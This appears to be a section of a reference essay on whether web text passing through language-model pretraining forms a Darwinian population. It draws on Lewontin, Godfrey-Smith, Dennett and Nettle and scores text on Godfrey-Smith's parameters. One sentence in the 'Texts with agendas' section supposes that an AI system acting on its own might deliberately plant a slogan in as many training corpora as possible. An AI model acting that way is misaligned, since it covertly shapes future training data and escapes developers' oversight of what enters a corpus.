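Lewontin himself didn't think his conditions applied to culture. In *Does culture evolve?* (1999), he and the historian Joseph Fracchia argued that culture doesn't divide into separate units, and that people absorb it by living in a society rather than inheriting it in discrete acts of transmission. They also held that what spreads depends on social power and on the history of particular institutions, which a count of individuals and their traits leaves out.

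The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* finds few signs of consensus about which units evolve, even after a hundred years of different answers. Godfrey-Smith replied to the objection about power that culture could begin as a population and turn into something else. Dennett compares this to how cells lost much of their independence when they became parts of bodies. W. G. Runciman's reply, *Culture does evolve*, argues that evolutionary theory has already combined general explanations with the study of particular histories, for both species and cultures. If so, a society's unique history doesn't rule out selection within it.

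Fracchia and Lewontin weren't writing about language models, and their argument applies better to some model-generated text than to others. Texts have clearer boundaries than customs do, because a file has a definite start and end. But training on a corpus resembles absorbing a culture much more than receiving a gene, and a handful of developers have more power over what enters a corpus than any group of people has over a spoken language. Their objection is therefore weakest when one site copies a page from another, and strongest when a model learns a style in training and reproduces it.

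### Does the Price equation prove too much?

Critics of literal selection can object that the Price equation applies to too many kinds of change. Suppose storms wash the small pebbles off a beach, so the average pebble gets bigger. The entire change can appear in the equation's selection term, as it can when web pages are culled. If texts evolve only in the sense that the equation fits them, then pebbles evolve in the same sense.

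The Price equation balances whichever old pages we count as the parents of the new ones, so we can get any split we like between selection and transmission by choosing the parents. Suppose two of ten old pages contain "pivotal", and four of ten new pages do. If we assign one new page to each old page as its offspring, all the old pages have equal fitness, so the whole rise of 20 percentage points is transmission. If we instead assign the four new pages with "pivotal" to the two old pages with it, and the other six new pages to the other eight old ones, the whole rise is selection.

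So fitting the equation is no evidence that texts evolve. The evidence has to come from the causes that make one page the parent of another. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* also requires that, for three individuals to form a Darwinian population, each must affect the fitness of the other two. This would exclude many arbitrary collections. A page about kettles and a page about tax that never compete for a place in a corpus would then belong to a mere aggregation, even if both have descendants.

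Once it is settled which items are the parents of which, though, the equation is useful. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, concedes that it is a tautology and predicts nothing, but uses it to separate causes that can produce the same change. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones, and recorded how unpredictable their songs were. In one version, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but tended to simplify what they heard. In the last, singers with complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners forgot so many of the surprising turns that the songs still got simpler.

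Average complexity fell along almost the same curve in all three versions, although selection caused the fall in the first, was absent from the second and opposed it in the third. Nettle explains that biologists can usually treat a steady trend as a sign of selection because DNA copying is accurate and unaffected by content, which keeps the transmission term close to zero. People change what they learn in consistent directions, so a cultural trend isn't the same kind of evidence. The retelling experiments suggest that language models also change what they learn in consistent directions.

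Separating the two terms requires an experiment in which only one can operate. Nettle describes one study in which the public chose among computer-generated tunes, with no learner to distort them, and another in which people passed on what they had learned without choosing among versions. Both produced steady change towards features that recur in human music. Guo and colleagues similarly compared a quality filter with a random one for model-written text, though their models could also distort what they learned.

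Nettle mainly asks whether the Darwinian description is *useful*, since we can always define "Darwinian" broadly enough to fit. He would reserve it for cases with countable individuals and one-way descent, where selection produces much of the design. Lamarck also thought that species changed gradually, but he attributed the change to organisms altering themselves in response to their needs, which belongs in the transmission term. A theory of culture that relies mostly on that term is closer to Lamarck's than to Darwin's. Nettle also worries that people remember the comparison with genes and forget the qualifications. In *Hanging On To The Edges*, Nettle (2017) remarked that after about forty years of these ideas, social science journals were not full of calculations of cultural fitness.

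Text that passes through pretraining does badly by Nettle's standard, because its parentage is obscure and models' own tendencies have large effects. It does better than culture in two respects. First, influence between finished pages runs only one way, since a page from 2026 can't influence one from 2023. When two colleagues revise a theory by email, each influences the other repeatedly, and neither is the ancestor. Second, developers can record exactly which pages a filter kept, so at that stage they can measure fitness in a way nobody can for folk songs. Riis has already used the Wright-Fisher model to derive exact results about how words disappear. Borrowing from population biology therefore seems worthwhile for filters and for drift, whatever we decide about the stages in between.

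### Texts with agendas

People who talk of selection often start to talk of strategy, saying that a phrase "tries" to get into the next corpus or "hides" from editors. Godfrey-Smith warns against thinking about genes and memes this way, calling it "an uneasy mix of the metaphorical and the literal". He borrows the label *Darwinian paranoia* from the biologist Richard Francis, who used it for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every outcome of evolution. Godfrey-Smith thinks the psychological appeal of stories about hidden agents makes them seem to explain more than they do.

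Dennett replied that the mixture is an advantage. He recommends the *intentional stance*, his term for predicting how something will behave by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Biologists who study *transposons*, stretches of DNA that insert themselves elsewhere in the genome, find it useful to think of an arms race between transposons and the genetic elements that combat them. Dennett had expected the book to give examples of researchers misled by this habit, but he found none. He also pointed out that Godfrey-Smith himself writes that bodies "suppress" the evolution of their cells, and quotes with approval a colleague's phrase about aligning "reproductive interests".

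Godfrey-Smith answered that "suppress" is ordinary language about causes, though he granted the point about interests. He objects to the idea that evolution is a contest between underlying agents that persist while bodies come and go, not to the study of adaptation. To show how this idea could mislead, he describes a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. Some organisms carry gene A and others gene B. Either gene makes its carrier produce a chemical that helps its neighbours but somewhat harms the carrier. No organism can survive with both genes. If A carriers live with B carriers, and organisms with neither gene live with each other, both genes spread, even though help from an A carrier never reaches another A carrier. Anyone who believes that altruism needs a selfish gene to receive the benefits would wrongly expect helping to die out.

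One could call this reciprocity between two selfish genes. Godfrey-Smith replies that the label adds nothing true to the facts about who lives with whom and who benefits. The example shows that thinking of genes as agents can mislead, but it doesn't answer Dennett's complaint that nobody has shown it misleading working biologists. Godfrey-Smith concedes that his book doesn't document such cases.

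We can easily describe selection among texts without treating the texts as agents. Godfrey-Smith suggests asking what would happen if a certain variant appeared in a certain population. Instead of saying that "vegetative electron microscopy" evades editors, we can say that editors who don't recognise the phrase leave it in. The warning against treating replicators as agents matters more for texts than for genes, because real agents may spread texts deliberately. A spammer may plan to get a slogan into as many corpora as possible, and an AI system that acts on its own might do the same. If we describe the slogan itself as having a plan, we blur the difference between a text that somebody planted and one that spread without anyone intending it. A literal claim about selection depends on that difference.

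### Scoring texts as Darwinian populations

The table scores text that passes through pretraining on five of Godfrey-Smith's parameters. The scores are this reference's own judgement. Nobody has measured these parameters for model-written text, and a reasonable person could move several scores by one step. The column for a habit of style compares documents by how strongly they show the habit.

| Parameter | Exact string | Habit of style | Whole document |
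|---|---|---|---|
| *H*, fidelity of heredity | Medium: models can recite very common strings but almost never a new one | Medium: a corpus's style partly carries over to the next, but single pages have no clear parents | Low: models hardly ever reproduce a whole page |
| *V*, abundance of variation | Medium: wordings vary widely, but the strings that models copy well have few variants | Medium: human writing varies, while models tend towards shared forms | High: nearly every page differs from every other |
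| *C*, smoothness of the fitness landscape | Low: a changed version of a common string loses the advantage of being common | High: a slightly clearer page is slightly more likely to get published | Medium: small edits usually matter little, but some push a page over a filter's cut-off |
| *α*, competition | High among alternatives: a model's next-token probabilities add up to 1, so one wording gains at another's expense | Medium: styles share a limited amount of training text, but one clear page needn't exclude another | Low: many filters judge each page separately, and mainly near-duplicates displace each other |
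| *S*, dependence on intrinsic features | Low: success depends on the surrounding page and the number of existing copies | Medium: readers and some filters respond to style, but developers can override it in post-training | Medium: some filters respond to the words, while crawling also depends on links and location |

Exact strings are copied in the most gene-like way, but they score low on C (how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in form) and S (how much differences in reproduction depend on intrinsic features), so they have little prospect of gradual improvement. Whole documents vary a lot, but training does not pass on that variation.

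Habits of style have no low scores in the table, so they are the best candidates for selection in the text cycle. Their H score is the least certain in the table because it rests mainly on experiments that restarted training from the same original model in every generation. That score would fall to low if models with different starting weights were trained on corpora with different amounts of numbering and still used the same amount of numbering in their answers.
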